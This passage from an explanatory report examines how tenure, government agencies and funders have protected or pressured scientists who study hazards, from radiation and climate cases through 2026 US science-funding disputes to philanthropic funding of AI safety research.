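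Novelty is also a poor measure of courage. A survey of lead in one city's tap water would cite standard chemistry papers and might count as conventional, though it could turn a state government against its author. A paper that combined physics and ecology in an unusual way could score as highly novel without angering anyone.

The study by Tripodi and colleagues is more reassuring about whether professors stop working once they have tenure. Publication rates fell after tenure in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, but stayed near their peak in fields that rely on laboratories, such as biology and chemistry. The researchers leave the reason open, but laboratory scientists still have students and staff to support, and most still need the next grant. Tenure may therefore relieve the least pressure in the fields that produce most hazard research.

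### Does tenure come too late?

Critics of tenure can argue that it protects the wrong people. A university can watch a young scientist for up to seven years before deciding whether to grant tenure. By then it may have removed the troublemakers, and the scientists who remain may have learned to avoid trouble.

Nobody can settle this from the Tripodi data, because everyone in the main sample had won tenure. The comparison group includes both people who were denied tenure and people who never sought a tenured post. Testing the objection would require knowing what the rejected candidates were studying and whom they had offended. Two-thirds of professors did take up a new topic, which suggests that probation doesn't permanently fix their interests.

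The case of Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at Berkeley, shows how hard it is to tell whether a scientist was denied tenure for criticism. Chapela had criticized the university's multimillion-dollar research deal with Novartis, one of the companies whose farm businesses became Syngenta. A faculty committee and a panel of specialists both recommended him for tenure, but a university senate committee overruled them in late 2003. He blamed his criticism of the deal. *Berkeley Reverses Tenure Denial of Outspoken University Critic*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, reports that the university later reversed the decision. The reversal doesn't prove that his criticism caused the denial, but a candidate with less publicity might not have gotten a second decision. Hayes had won tenure at Berkeley three years before Chapela's denial, but he was not yet publicly at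 odds with a company.

Most American faculty do not have tenure, so it cannot protect them. According to the AAUP's analysis of federal data, 24 percent of faculty had full-time tenured posts in fall 2021, down from about 39 percent in 1987. Over the same period, the share in jobs outside the tenure system rose from about 47 percent to 68 percent. These figures include community colleges and part-time teachers, so the tenured share is surely higher among scientists who run laboratories. But long-term research jobs with no route to tenure, like van Heerden's, are common at research universities too.

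### Smaller salaries and new state laws

Tenure gives many health scientists less protection because it may guarantee only part of their pay, as the Tufts professors discovered. Medical and public health schools employ far more researchers than tuition could support, because they hired people on the assumption that federal grants would cover much of their salaries. Needleman advised young investigators not to fill out their salaries with contract work, which "can carry pressure, even if unstated, to find a certain effect". He conceded that this advice was hard to follow when grants were scarce.

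Several states have also made tenure easier to lose. Texas passed a law in 2023 that requires a review of every tenured professor at its public universities at least once every six years and lists grounds for dismissal, including unprofessional conduct that harms the institution. Florida's university board adopted five-year reviews the same year, under a 2022 law. Indiana introduced five-year reviews in 2024 that consider whether professors have promoted "intellectual diversity", and added productivity reviews in 2025. Ohio and Kentucky passed laws in 2025 under which tenured professors can be dismissed for poor reviews.

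None of these laws is aimed at hazard research, and many universities already reviewed their tenured professors, but an administrator could use the laws against a scientist who reports a hazard. The LSU officials who thought van Heerden was costing the university federal money might well have described that loss as harm to the institution. Needleman found that a misconduct inquiry can stop almost all of a scientist's output for long stretches, so a professor in his position might fail a productivity review without anyone having to criticize the findings.

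### Which needs does tenure meet?

Tenure partly meets two of a hazard researcher's four needs, the first (a secure salary) and the fourth (the right to publish). It protects the job much better than the pay. Van Heerden had a state salary but no secure claim to his job, which left him with neither once the dean decided against him. A scientist needs both a secure job and secure pay, so an endowed post, in which invested money pays a tenured professor's salary, offers more than tenure alone.

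Tenure protects a scientist's right to publish only from interference by their own university. This matters because universities often want money from the people their scientists criticize. Tenure does not help scientists get project funding or access. A tenured professor who asked for the supercomputer time that van Heerden wanted could have gotten the same answer.

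## When did government laboratories and agencies fail their own scientists?

Public funding gives hazard researchers little protection when the funding agency stands to lose from their findings. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) readily let Sherwood Rowland add CFCs to his yearly chemistry proposal. But the AEC also built nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power, and it treated scientists who reported harm from radiation much more harshly. NASA's climate scientists later faced similar but milder pressure. Officials seldom needed to fire anyone, because they could edit a paper, transfer staff, let a contract end or turn down an interview.

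### Wilhelm Hueper and the uranium mines

Wilhelm Hueper, a German-born pathologist, wrote the first textbook on occupational cancer in 1942. According to the National Library of Medicine, he had worked at DuPont's laboratory, and he ran the Environmental Cancer Section of the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, from 1948 to 1964.

*The Uranium Miners*, a chapter by the presidential advisory committee ACHRE, recounts that in 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promised to buy American uranium ore at a guaranteed price, which set off a rush to the Colorado Plateau. Uranium decays into radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products lodge in the lungs. Hueper knew that uranium miners in central Europe had been dying of lung cancer. By his account, his superiors told him in 1952, at the AEC's behest, to cut the hazards of uranium mining from a talk to Colorado doctors. He refused and withdrew,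 and he said that his superiors later kept him from field research on workers' cancers. Sawyer, a Washington Post writer, found him still angry at 82 that nobody had done nearly enough about cancer hazards.

The AEC did not employ Hueper, so if his account is right, it could influence a scientist through another agency. It could also correctly say that it had no authority over private mines, although it was the only buyer of their uranium ore. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history of nuclear regulation, explains that Congress gave the AEC control of the ore only after it left the ground.

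Later research proved Hueper right about the mines. The Public Health Service considered a radon level of 100 units acceptable but found a median of 3,100 in one group of 48 mines. By the end of 1962, lung cancer had killed 11 of 768 men who had worked underground for at least five years, ten times the expected number. NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, later counted 371 lung cancer deaths among white uranium miners, when about 64 were expected.

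Hueper also had scientific disagreements with his colleagues. *Discovering Environmental Cancer*, a history of his work, describes him as the leading defender of older methods that looked for cancer hazards mainly in the workplace. After the war, epidemiologists turned to comparing risks statistically across groups of people. They were right about smoking as a cause of lung cancer, which Hueper played down, but the article argues that their methods made it easier to miss hazards confined to a few workplaces.

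### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin at Livermore

John Gofman started with better assurances than most government scientists get. In 1963 he became head of a new program on the health effects of radiation at the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. The University of California ran the laboratory, and Gofman kept his professorship at Berkeley. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995), he recalled warning the commission that he would not hide anything the public ought to know. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had supervised his doctorate, replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth."

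About three months later, Gofman said, an AEC official asked him and five others to talk a colleague, Harold Knapp, out of publishing a paper. Knapp had calculated that fallout might have given some people in Utah a hundred times the dose of radioactive iodine that the AEC had acknowledged. The six scientists checked his work and found it sound, and Knapp published it.

In 1969, the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Arthur Tamplin, who worked under Gofman, wrote a rebuttal, in which he estimated that fallout could have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. The AEC's head of biology and medicine liked the rebuttal but urged him to move the estimates to a specialist journal. Tamplin refused, and the AEC did not stop him from publishing them.

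That fall Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. Federal rules allowed the general population an average exposure of 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year. The two scientists calculated that if everyone in the country received that much, it would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They asked for a limit at least ten times lower.

Roger Batzel, an associate director of the laboratory, then made cuts to Tamplin's next conference paper. Gofman said Batzel left only the prepositions and conjunctions. Walker calls that an exaggeration, because the paper Tamplin delivered was still forceful, but he also calls the censorship "indefensible". The AEC's commissioners had decided to leave criticism of Gofman and Tamplin to other scientists.

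By July 1970 the laboratory had transferred eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff. It said that budgets were shrinking everywhere, that seven had moved by mutual agreement, and that the work of three others did not deserve priority. The AEC also cited "relative scientific productivity". Walker, who had access to the agency's records, concluded that the transfers were "retaliatory in intent and effect".

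Gofman later lost his own research money. He said that in 1972 the AEC told the laboratory it could either end his $250,000-a-year program on chromosomes and cancer or lose the same sum elsewhere, which would put 13 other people out of work. He asked the National Cancer Institute to take over the funding. Its director sounded optimistic, but a lower official turned Gofman down, and he closed the program and went back to Berkeley full time. Two Livermore scientists had privately told him that they agreed with his radiation figures, but they would not help him because, unlike him, they had no professorship to return to.

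Gofman and Tamplin were difficult opponents. Gofman accused critics of lying and told one physicist he must be an idiot. The AEC's staff also had serious objections to the estimate of 17,000 cases. The estimate relied on data from high doses, and nobody expected the whole population to receive a dose that the rules allowed only at a power plant's boundary. One commissioner estimated that all the plants operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case a year.

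Later science supports the two men's estimate of the risk per rad better than their warnings about nuclear power. Their figure of 17,000 cases among about 200 million Americans receiving 0.17 rads each works out to one case for every 2,000 person-rads. In 2006 a National Academies committee estimated that a dose of about 10 rads would give cancer to roughly one person in 100. That is one case for every 1,000 person-rads, or about 34,000 cases from the same exposure. Scientists still dispute whether risk stays proportional to dose at such low levels. The real doses from power plants were tiny, so Walker has good reason to call the pair's forecasts of cancer from nuclear power implausible.

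Their protest did change policy. Calabrese writes in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that it greatly influenced how governments assess cancer risk. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets for power plants that in effect cut the public's permitted exposure a hundredfold. Gofman and Tamplin had first requested a tenfold cut.

### Thomas Mancuso and the Hanford workers

In 1964 the AEC contracted with the University of Pittsburgh for a study, led by Thomas Mancuso, of workers at several nuclear sites, including the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. In 1974 a researcher in that state reported excess cancers among workers at a nuclear plant there. Mancuso said that officials wanted to use his preliminary findings to rebut this report, and that they ended his contract in 1977 because he refused to release the findings. The Department of Energy, which had inherited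 the study, said that he was not producing publishable results.

Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) mostly supported the department. According to GAO's *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979), officials had long been dissatisfied and had seriously considered replacing Mancuso years before the Washington findings were known. GAO criticized them for not acting sooner. But it saw an "image problem" in the choice of replacements, because the department was giving a safety study to contractors that were helping it develop nuclear power.

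*The Health Effects of Low-Dose Radiation on Atomic Workers*, a history based on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, is much harsher. It argues that officials thought the study's design inadequate but funded it anyway, to give workers proof that their exposures were safe. When the study seemed likely to show more cancer, they transferred control of it to the employer.

Both accounts may be partly right. GAO's dates weaken the charge that the department dropped Mancuso only because of the Washington dispute. But the dates don't explain why officials had spent more than a decade funding work they considered poor. A wish for reassuring results would explain that.

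The scientific evidence is also mixed. In 1977 Mancuso and two British colleagues, Alice Stewart and George Kneale, reported a link between radiation and cancer deaths at Hanford. Critics who reanalyzed the data found no convincing link. Much later, the International Nuclear Workers Study pooled records of more than 300,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that cancer deaths rose with dose, though far less steeply than Mancuso's team had reported.

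### James Hansen and NASA's press office

James Hansen had directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a climate laboratory in New York, since 1981. In December 2005, National Public Radio asked to interview him, and the press office at NASA headquarters refused. After newspapers reported complaints like his, 14 senators asked for an investigation. NASA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, interviewed 59 witnesses, reviewed more than 10,000 pages and examined six computers.

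The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) found that NASA's press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science from the fall of 2004 to early 2006. Scientists and career press officers said that political appointees had delayed, softened or dropped climate news releases to suit the Bush administration. The appointees answered that many drafts were badly written or too technical. The investigators found the scientists more persuasive. NASA blamed a junior appointee acting alone for refusing a request to interview the climate scientist James Hansen, but the investigators thought the appointee had followed the office's general practice. The refusal stemmed partly from a worry that Hansen would talk about policy.

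Nobody had blocked Hansen's research. NASA's climate findings still appeared in journals and at conferences, and in a separate audit none of 287 NASA authors reported that their work had been suppressed. The investigators found no credible evidence that senior NASA or White House officials had ordered the press office to play down climate change, but the White House science office never answered their requests for further interviews.

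The inspector general did not judge the climate science itself, but the evidence that people are warming the planet has only grown stronger since.

### Ordinary decisions with a second purpose

| Scientist | Pressure | Official explanation | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hueper | Censored talk and limits on field research, by his account | The AEC had no legal authority over private mines | Right about uranium miners, wrong about smoking |
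| Gofman and Tamplin | Edited paper, staff transfers, lost research money | Smaller budgets, higher priorities and low productivity | Risk per rad plausible, forecasts for nuclear power far too high |
| Mancuso | Contract ended and study moved | Too few publishable results | Some risk to workers, but smaller than he reported |
| Hansen | Refused interview, delayed or weakened news releases | Poor drafts, and concern that he would discuss policy | Right about human-caused warming |

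The NASA investigators cite law professor Robert Kuehn, who distinguishes between preventing unwelcome data from being created and blocking the release of existing data. Hansen faced only the second. Losing staff, money or a contract is more serious because it can prevent research from being done, and the public may never learn what that research would have found.

Laboratories have to cut budgets, and agencies should be able to end a slow project, so a decision that hurts a critic may not be a reprisal. Comparing the critic with colleagues can help show whether it was. Gofman lost two of his twelve staff in 1970 and did not call it a reprisal, since other groups had lost as many. Tamplin lost eleven, far more than other groups. Timing is also useful, and it is the department's best evidence in the Mancuso case.

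The choice of investigator also matters. Gofman recalled that the AEC's inspector found no evidence of harassment, but Walker, writing two decades later, concluded that the agency had retaliated against Tamplin.

Clair Patterson moved to a funder with no stake in the answer, but none of these scientists could easily do the same. The AEC or its successors owned the nuclear sites where Mancuso's subjects worked. Gofman tried another agency, but it turned him down.

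### Did breaking up the AEC help?

Congress abolished the AEC in 1975 because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. Weapons and reactor development went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The breakup gave nuclear plants a regulator that did not also have to promote them, but it left the health studies of nuclear workers with the agency that owned the weapons plants. Mancuso's sponsor therefore still had a stake in his findings, and he lost his contract two years after the breakup.

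Competition between agencies had already done some good before the breakup. In 1970 President Nixon gave the new EPA authority over public exposure to radiation outside the boundaries of nuclear plants. Walker attributes the AEC's stricter 1971 proposal partly to fear that the EPA would act first and take credit. Seaborg argued that deferring to the EPA would harm his agency. Criticism from Gofman and Tamplin added to the pressure.

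Walker's book itself counts slightly in the reform's favor. He wrote it as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, with what he describes as complete independence, and the commission reprinted it in 2010. But an agency can more easily publish criticism of a defunct predecessor than of itself.

### Moving the research elsewhere

A separate agency can study a hazard without having the power to control it, as happened with uranium miners. Colorado asked the Public Health Service to study the miners in 1949, and the Service measured the radon, counted the deaths and published the results. But it could not make anyone ventilate a mine, and the states, which could, hardly used that power. In May 1960 Colorado's deputy commissioner of mines said, "Our business is to keep the mines open," and admitted that as many as 98 percent of the state's uranium mines would have to stop work if they had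 to meet the radon standard.

In 1990 the Department of Energy agreed to let the Department of Health and Human Services manage most of its long-term health studies, including those of its workers, while it kept paying for them. An advisory panel to the energy secretary had heard at every public meeting that people did not trust the department's research. NIOSH, which is part of the health department, later supplied the American data for the international study that found more cancer deaths at higher doses. This is good evidence that the new managers could report harm even though the Department of Energy, which owned the weapons plants, still controlled the budget.

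### Scientific integrity policies

A scientific integrity policy bars an agency from altering or suppressing findings for political reasons, and usually also covers scientists' freedom to speak to reporters. NASA adopted new rules for its press office after the Hansen dispute, and in 2007 it gave the office's second-highest job to a career civil servant instead of a political appointee. The Obama administration later had agencies across the government write integrity policies.

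These policies can expose misconduct without leading to a penalty. In 2019 NOAA, which includes the federal weather service, issued an unsigned statement that backed President Trump's mistaken claim about the path of Hurricane Dorian and criticized its own forecasters. An outside panel found that the acting administrator, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's integrity policy. He kept his post until the administration ended, and in 2025 he returned to lead the agency.

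The policies are also easy to repeal. On May 23, 2025, Trump signed an order that revoked the Biden administration's scientific integrity policies and told agencies to return to those in force on January 19, 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Trump Signed Executive Order Directing Agencies to Revoke and Revise Agencies’ Scientific Integrity Policies* (2025). Agencies that had a policy on that date should still have one. The order applies across the executive branch, including the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

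*Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Trump, 2025) describes its purpose as making federally funded research transparent, rigorous and impartial. In September 2025, the Interior Department brought back a 2018 policy called "Promoting Open Science". *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* (Department of the Interior, 2025) says changes made since 2021 weakened data transparency and public trust. Open data is a reasonable goal, but a rule that favors studies with public data can count against research that uses confidential medical records, as much hazard research does.

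Critics say the order has done the opposite of what it promises. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on science policy, reports in *Under President Trump’s Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* that the EPA removed the integrity policy it had adopted in 2025. The group adds that the White House guidelines for carrying out the order do not tell agencies to protect scientists from censorship or retaliation. *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches 2026), by one of the group's analysts, concludes that protections have weakened across the government. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression of Science* (Gehrke and Pacenza 2026) reports that agencies have cited the "gold standard" to justify removing scientific information from public view.

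These are campaigners' judgments, and a year is a short time to measure the effect on research. But the order also has each agency head choose a senior political appointee to oversee complaints that someone has broken its rules. NASA's inspector general thought relying on political appointees was part of the problem there, because their job was to publicize research that could undercut the president's policies.

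## How secure is public funding for hazard science now?

Public funding for American hazard science is less secure than it looks from the federal budget. Congress refused most of the cuts the Trump administration wanted for fiscal 2026, but the National Science Foundation (NSF), which helped pay for Patterson's polar ice work and Edwards's sampling in Flint, still made far fewer grants. The administration held back some of the money and moved some to other uses.

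### What Congress gave and what the president asked for

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The president requested less than half of that for fiscal 2027, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding.

| NSF budget | Amount | Change from 2026 |
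|---|---|---|
| Enacted, fiscal 2026 | $8.75 billion | – |
| President's request, 2027 | About $3.96 billion | −55% |
| House committee, 2027 | $7 billion | −20% |
| Senate committee, 2027 | About $8.83 billion | +1% |

Last year's outcome is a reason to expect a final figure near the Senate's. For 2026, the president requested about $3.9 billion and a House bill would have provided $7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress ultimately approved funding only 3 percent below the 2025 level.

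As of December 8, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget or agreed on what to do next. A stopgap law funded the government through December 11, and another lapse would be the third of 2026, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. CBS News reported that House leaders had unveiled a short-term bill while the Senate was preparing a much larger package. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, describes a dispute over military action against Iran as a main obstacle, so funding for the science agencies depended partly on an issue unrelated to their work.

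Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. A stopgap generally keeps agencies at existing funding levels, so it would spare NSF a 20 percent cut for a few months. It would not require the agency to give the money to researchers.

### How appropriated money can miss the researcher

The government can withhold research money. According to Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, *Nature* reported that NSF planned to make 46 percent fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than its 2021–24 average. *Nature* attributed the drop mainly to the White House withholding $1 billion for a project called Grand Research Challenges. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes an October *New York Times* report that put the withheld amount at $1.4 billion, or about a fifth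 of NSF's main research budget.

NSF could still award its unspent 2026 money until the end of September 2027, because it has two years to spend each budget, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*. But a scientist who had to let a postdoctoral researcher go in the meantime may not be able to restart the work.

An agency can also move money between programs. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, traced these transfers in *IMHO* (Widder 2026). NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, but within it the six directorates that fund traditional research lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Funding for biology fell 27 percent, and funding for geosciences, excluding the polar program, fell 22 percent. The directorate for technology and partnerships gained $283 million, and most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, administration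 and polar research.

In a report accompanying the 2026 spending bill, Congress told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level, but all six were cut by more than that. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* reports that agency sources suspected the money was going to X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program for independent research teams. NSF has not explained the cuts, Widder writes.

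X-Labs would pay teams $10 million to $50 million a year through contracts with milestones, outside the rules for ordinary NSF grants. Large teams can be the right choice, as they were for the 1987 flights into the ozone hole. But such contracts would not have suited Rowland's early work, because he could not have set milestones for a hazard he had not yet found.

Paying grants in advance can reduce the number of new grants even if the budget stays the same. Suppose a program with $60 million a year supports 300 five-year grants at $200,000 a year each, and replaces 60 of them every year. If it starts paying all five years at once, each new grant costs $1 million. In the first year it still owes $48 million on 240 older grants, so it can afford only 12 new ones. The number of new grants returns to 60 in the fifth year, but by then the program has made 120 fewer than it would have under annual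 payments.

In 2025 the White House told NIH to fund many more of its grants in full up front. A smaller budget the next year can't reduce a hazard researcher's grant that is already fully funded, but the agency can still terminate the grant.

Grant terminations do the most immediate damage, because the scientist has already hired people. Kathleen Johnson, a geochemist with a project at UC Irvine, told Michigan Public (2025) that during the 2025 cancellations her team faced layoffs and scrambled to support its students over the summer. The team's NSF grant, about $1.5 million a year, was for making the geosciences more diverse.

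Johnson's project was not hazard research, but an agency could use the same power against a study that found harm. An August 2025 executive order told agencies to have political appointees review new awards, and to add terms letting the agency end a grant that no longer fits its priorities. An official could then stop a study whose findings were unwelcome without disputing its science.

### The fall in new grants

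NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to AAU, an association of research universities. The annual average for 2021–24 was about 11,380. The next year was worse. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks federal grants, found that NSF made no awards from June 4 to June 12, 2026.

Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025. *Nature*'s figures give a similar total of about 6,150 (54 percent of 11,380). The money NSF had committed fell less than the number of awards, dropping 22 percent from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion.

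The AAU reported that NSF had committed $2.2 billion by early July, compared with $2.7 billion a year earlier. Republicans on the House Science Committee argued at a June hearing that NSF's total funding was "very commensurate" with earlier years, but these figures do not support that claim well.

Tenured professors will generally keep their jobs through a shortage like this one. Marcel Agüeros, president of the American Astronomical Society, told Zhang that an ordinary NSF grant mostly pays junior researchers. Mario Molina held that kind of position when he chose to study CFCs from Rowland's list. Joshua Rosenbloom, who studies the economics of science, added that people can use their reserves to get through a temporary cut, but find that harder to justify when they don't know whether the cut will end.

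### NSF loses its board

The National Science Board helps govern NSF and independently advises the president and Congress. It usually has 25 members, who serve staggered six-year terms. Trump fired all of them in April 2026, as PBS's *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* describes. He had not appointed replacements by late August, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. NSF had also lacked a confirmed director since April 2025 and had lost roughly a third of its staff.

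Members of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) protested in a letter in May. But Congress had already given up some of its influence over the National Science Foundation's board in 2012, when it stopped requiring Senate confirmation for board members. Widder criticizes that decision in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026).

It is hard to say how much protection researchers lost with the board. The board was in place throughout fiscal 2025, when NSF awards fell to a 40-year low, so it could not guarantee a normal year of grants. A working board could still have questioned the transfers in public and given Congress a view from inside the agency. The 2027 bills would fund the board whether or not it has members. The Senate would keep its budget at $5 million, and the House would add $50,000, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

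### NASA, the EPA and environmental health

NASA, which paid for most of the later ozone research, has kept most of its science budget so far. The House would cut NASA science by 18 percent to about $6 billion in 2027, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That implies a 2026 budget of about $7.3 billion, of which Earth science normally gets a little over $2 billion. The Senate would raise the science total slightly, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). But in February 2026 NASA paused new spending on 17 science programs while it waited for guidance from the White House budget office, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026). The affected missions included GRACE Follow-On, a pair of satellites that track water and ice by measuring changes in the Earth's gravity.

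The president and Congress also differ on funding for NOAA, NASA's partner in the Antarctic expeditions. The president's request would cut NOAA's budget by 28 percent, according to *The President’s FY27 Budget Request* (Schwing, 2026). The House would cut it by 5 percent, to $5.85 billion, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $6.2 billion, roughly the current level.

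In July 2025, the EPA announced that it was eliminating its Office of Research and Development, ten days after the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block on mass federal layoffs. The office's scientists studied air pollution, drinking water and toxic chemicals, and they worked separately from the offices that write the agency's rules. The office also gave grants to university researchers. The EPA created a smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions under the administrator, and said that its agency-wide staff cuts would save $748.8 million. It argued that the change would tie research more closely to its legal duties. That may make some research more useful to regulators, but it also brings the scientists closer to officials who have to defend the agency's decisions.

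The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) has a budget of roughly $900 million a year, which depends on the funding of its parent, NIH. Congress increased NIH's funding by $458.2 million, or 1 percent, for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. For 2027 the president has asked for a 13 percent cut, the Brennan Center notes. NIH had committed $32.8 billion to grants by September 12, 2026, and was on track to match the previous year's $35.3 billion, Quinn reports. But experts quoted in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) warn that the disruption is deeper than the steady total suggests. NIEHS could lose much of its grantmaking with little effect on NIH's total.

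### The administration's reasons

The White House's 2026 budget request proposed cuts to climate research, clean energy, "woke" social science and "programs in low priority areas of science", while keeping AI and quantum research at existing levels. The 2027 request would again concentrate NSF's money on AI and quantum research. In July 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged to a House committee that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NSF justified X-Labs as a way to take on problems that are hard to pursue in ordinary university and company laboratories.

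An elected government is entitled to prefer some research to other research, and the White House is not alone in complaining about grants. The Senate committee that rejected the NSF cuts also complained of poor accountability for grants in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. But climate research is hazard research, and its findings bear directly on the administration's energy policy. The federal government therefore has a stake in the results of the climate research it funds, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with radiation research.

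### Which safeguards held

The appropriations committees did the most to protect research. They kept NSF's 2026 budget at more than twice the president's request, and the Senate committee is trying to do so again. Congress can also save a particular project if enough members notice it. In June it rescued an ocean research network from NSF cuts (Mulkey 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*). The network keeps a long record of the sea, and projects like that can look dispensable until someone needs the record, as the British ozone readings did around 1980.

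Congress had much less control over what happened after it passed the budget. It put the 5 percent limit in a report, and directions in such reports ordinarily lack the force of law. The Senate's 2027 drafts add more reporting requirements. Its health bill, for example, continues to require agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Congress can learn of a transfer early from such a plan but can't use the plan to stop it.

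The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires a president who wants to cancel or delay appropriated spending to notify Congress in a special message, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews. GAO can find that an agency broke the law and can sue to have the money released, but it can't release the funds itself. The National Science Foundation's two-year budgets also make a delay harder to challenge, because the agency can say in the first year that it still intends to spend the money.

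Researchers have had mixed results in court. Federal judges blocked attempts by NIH and NSF to cap indirect costs at 15 percent, and one ruled the freeze on Harvard's funding unconstitutional. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed NIH to proceed with canceling about $783 million in grants, and indicated that claims for the money belonged in a different court. In November 2026 researchers sued over the planned closure of NSF's social science directorate, which funds 64 percent of American research in those fields, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. Even a successful lawsuit can come too late, because a three-year grant may expire before the appeals end, and by then the students have usually gone elsewhere.

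### Several agencies, one government

After Patterson lost his oil-industry funding, he could turn to several federal agencies. A scientist today can still apply to NSF, NIH, NASA and NOAA, but all four answer to the same White House, whose budget office can delay money at several of them at once. Having several federal funders therefore protects a scientist much less from a hostile president than from a hostile official at one agency.

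Funders outside the federal government would add more security than another federal agency. Britain, for example, paid for the Halley Bay readings that revealed the ozone hole, so cuts to NASA's budget could not have ended them. American states, university endowments and private foundations can support a scientist through a few years of poor federal funding, although few of them could replace $1.4 billion. AI researchers are also vulnerable to federal cuts because NSF leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing power.

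## Who pays for outside research on frontier AI risks?

Philanthropies pay for far more outside research on AI risks than any government program does, and AI developers help pay for some of the government programs. The largest of the philanthropies, Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, AI security and building up the field. The National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million over two years on a safe AI program that has since closed. Even scientists who take no company money usually need a developer's cooperation to study one of the strongest models closely.

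### Philanthropic money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI and biosecurity in 2024 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August alone. These totals overstate research funding, because building a field also means paying for things like training and conferences.

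Some single grants from Coefficient Giving match or exceed whole public programs. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The British-led Alignment Project divided about the same amount (£27 million) among 60 projects. Another nonprofit, Resolution, received $160 million, as it reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Other philanthropies are smaller. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, according to a staff member cited in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

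Professors can get some of this money through nonprofits that pass it on. One of them, FAR.AI, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for this purpose and has funded researchers at Berkeley, Maryland and ETH Zurich. FAR.AI explains in *Grantmaking* that it considers only people nominated by experts, because it can't evaluate more. This is probably quicker than peer review, but good scientists the experts don't know can't apply. The National Research Council chose its 1970 lead committee in much the same way and left out Clair Patterson.

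Philanthropies don't sell AI models, but their donors may own shares in companies that do. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. Moskovitz's fortune is Coefficient Giving's main source of money. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic had done so by late November 2026.

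Donors with AI shares have a financial interest in the results, since a finding that led to strict regulation could cost them money. But people who give fortunes to safety research presumably want to hear about the dangers. The more practical worry is that their giving could fall just when the companies are in trouble and cutting their own safety staff. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. One replied that Claude, Anthropic's model, had put the chance at 10 percent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. That is partly right, but a company's existing models would still be in use after its share price fell.

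### Public programs and the developers' own fund

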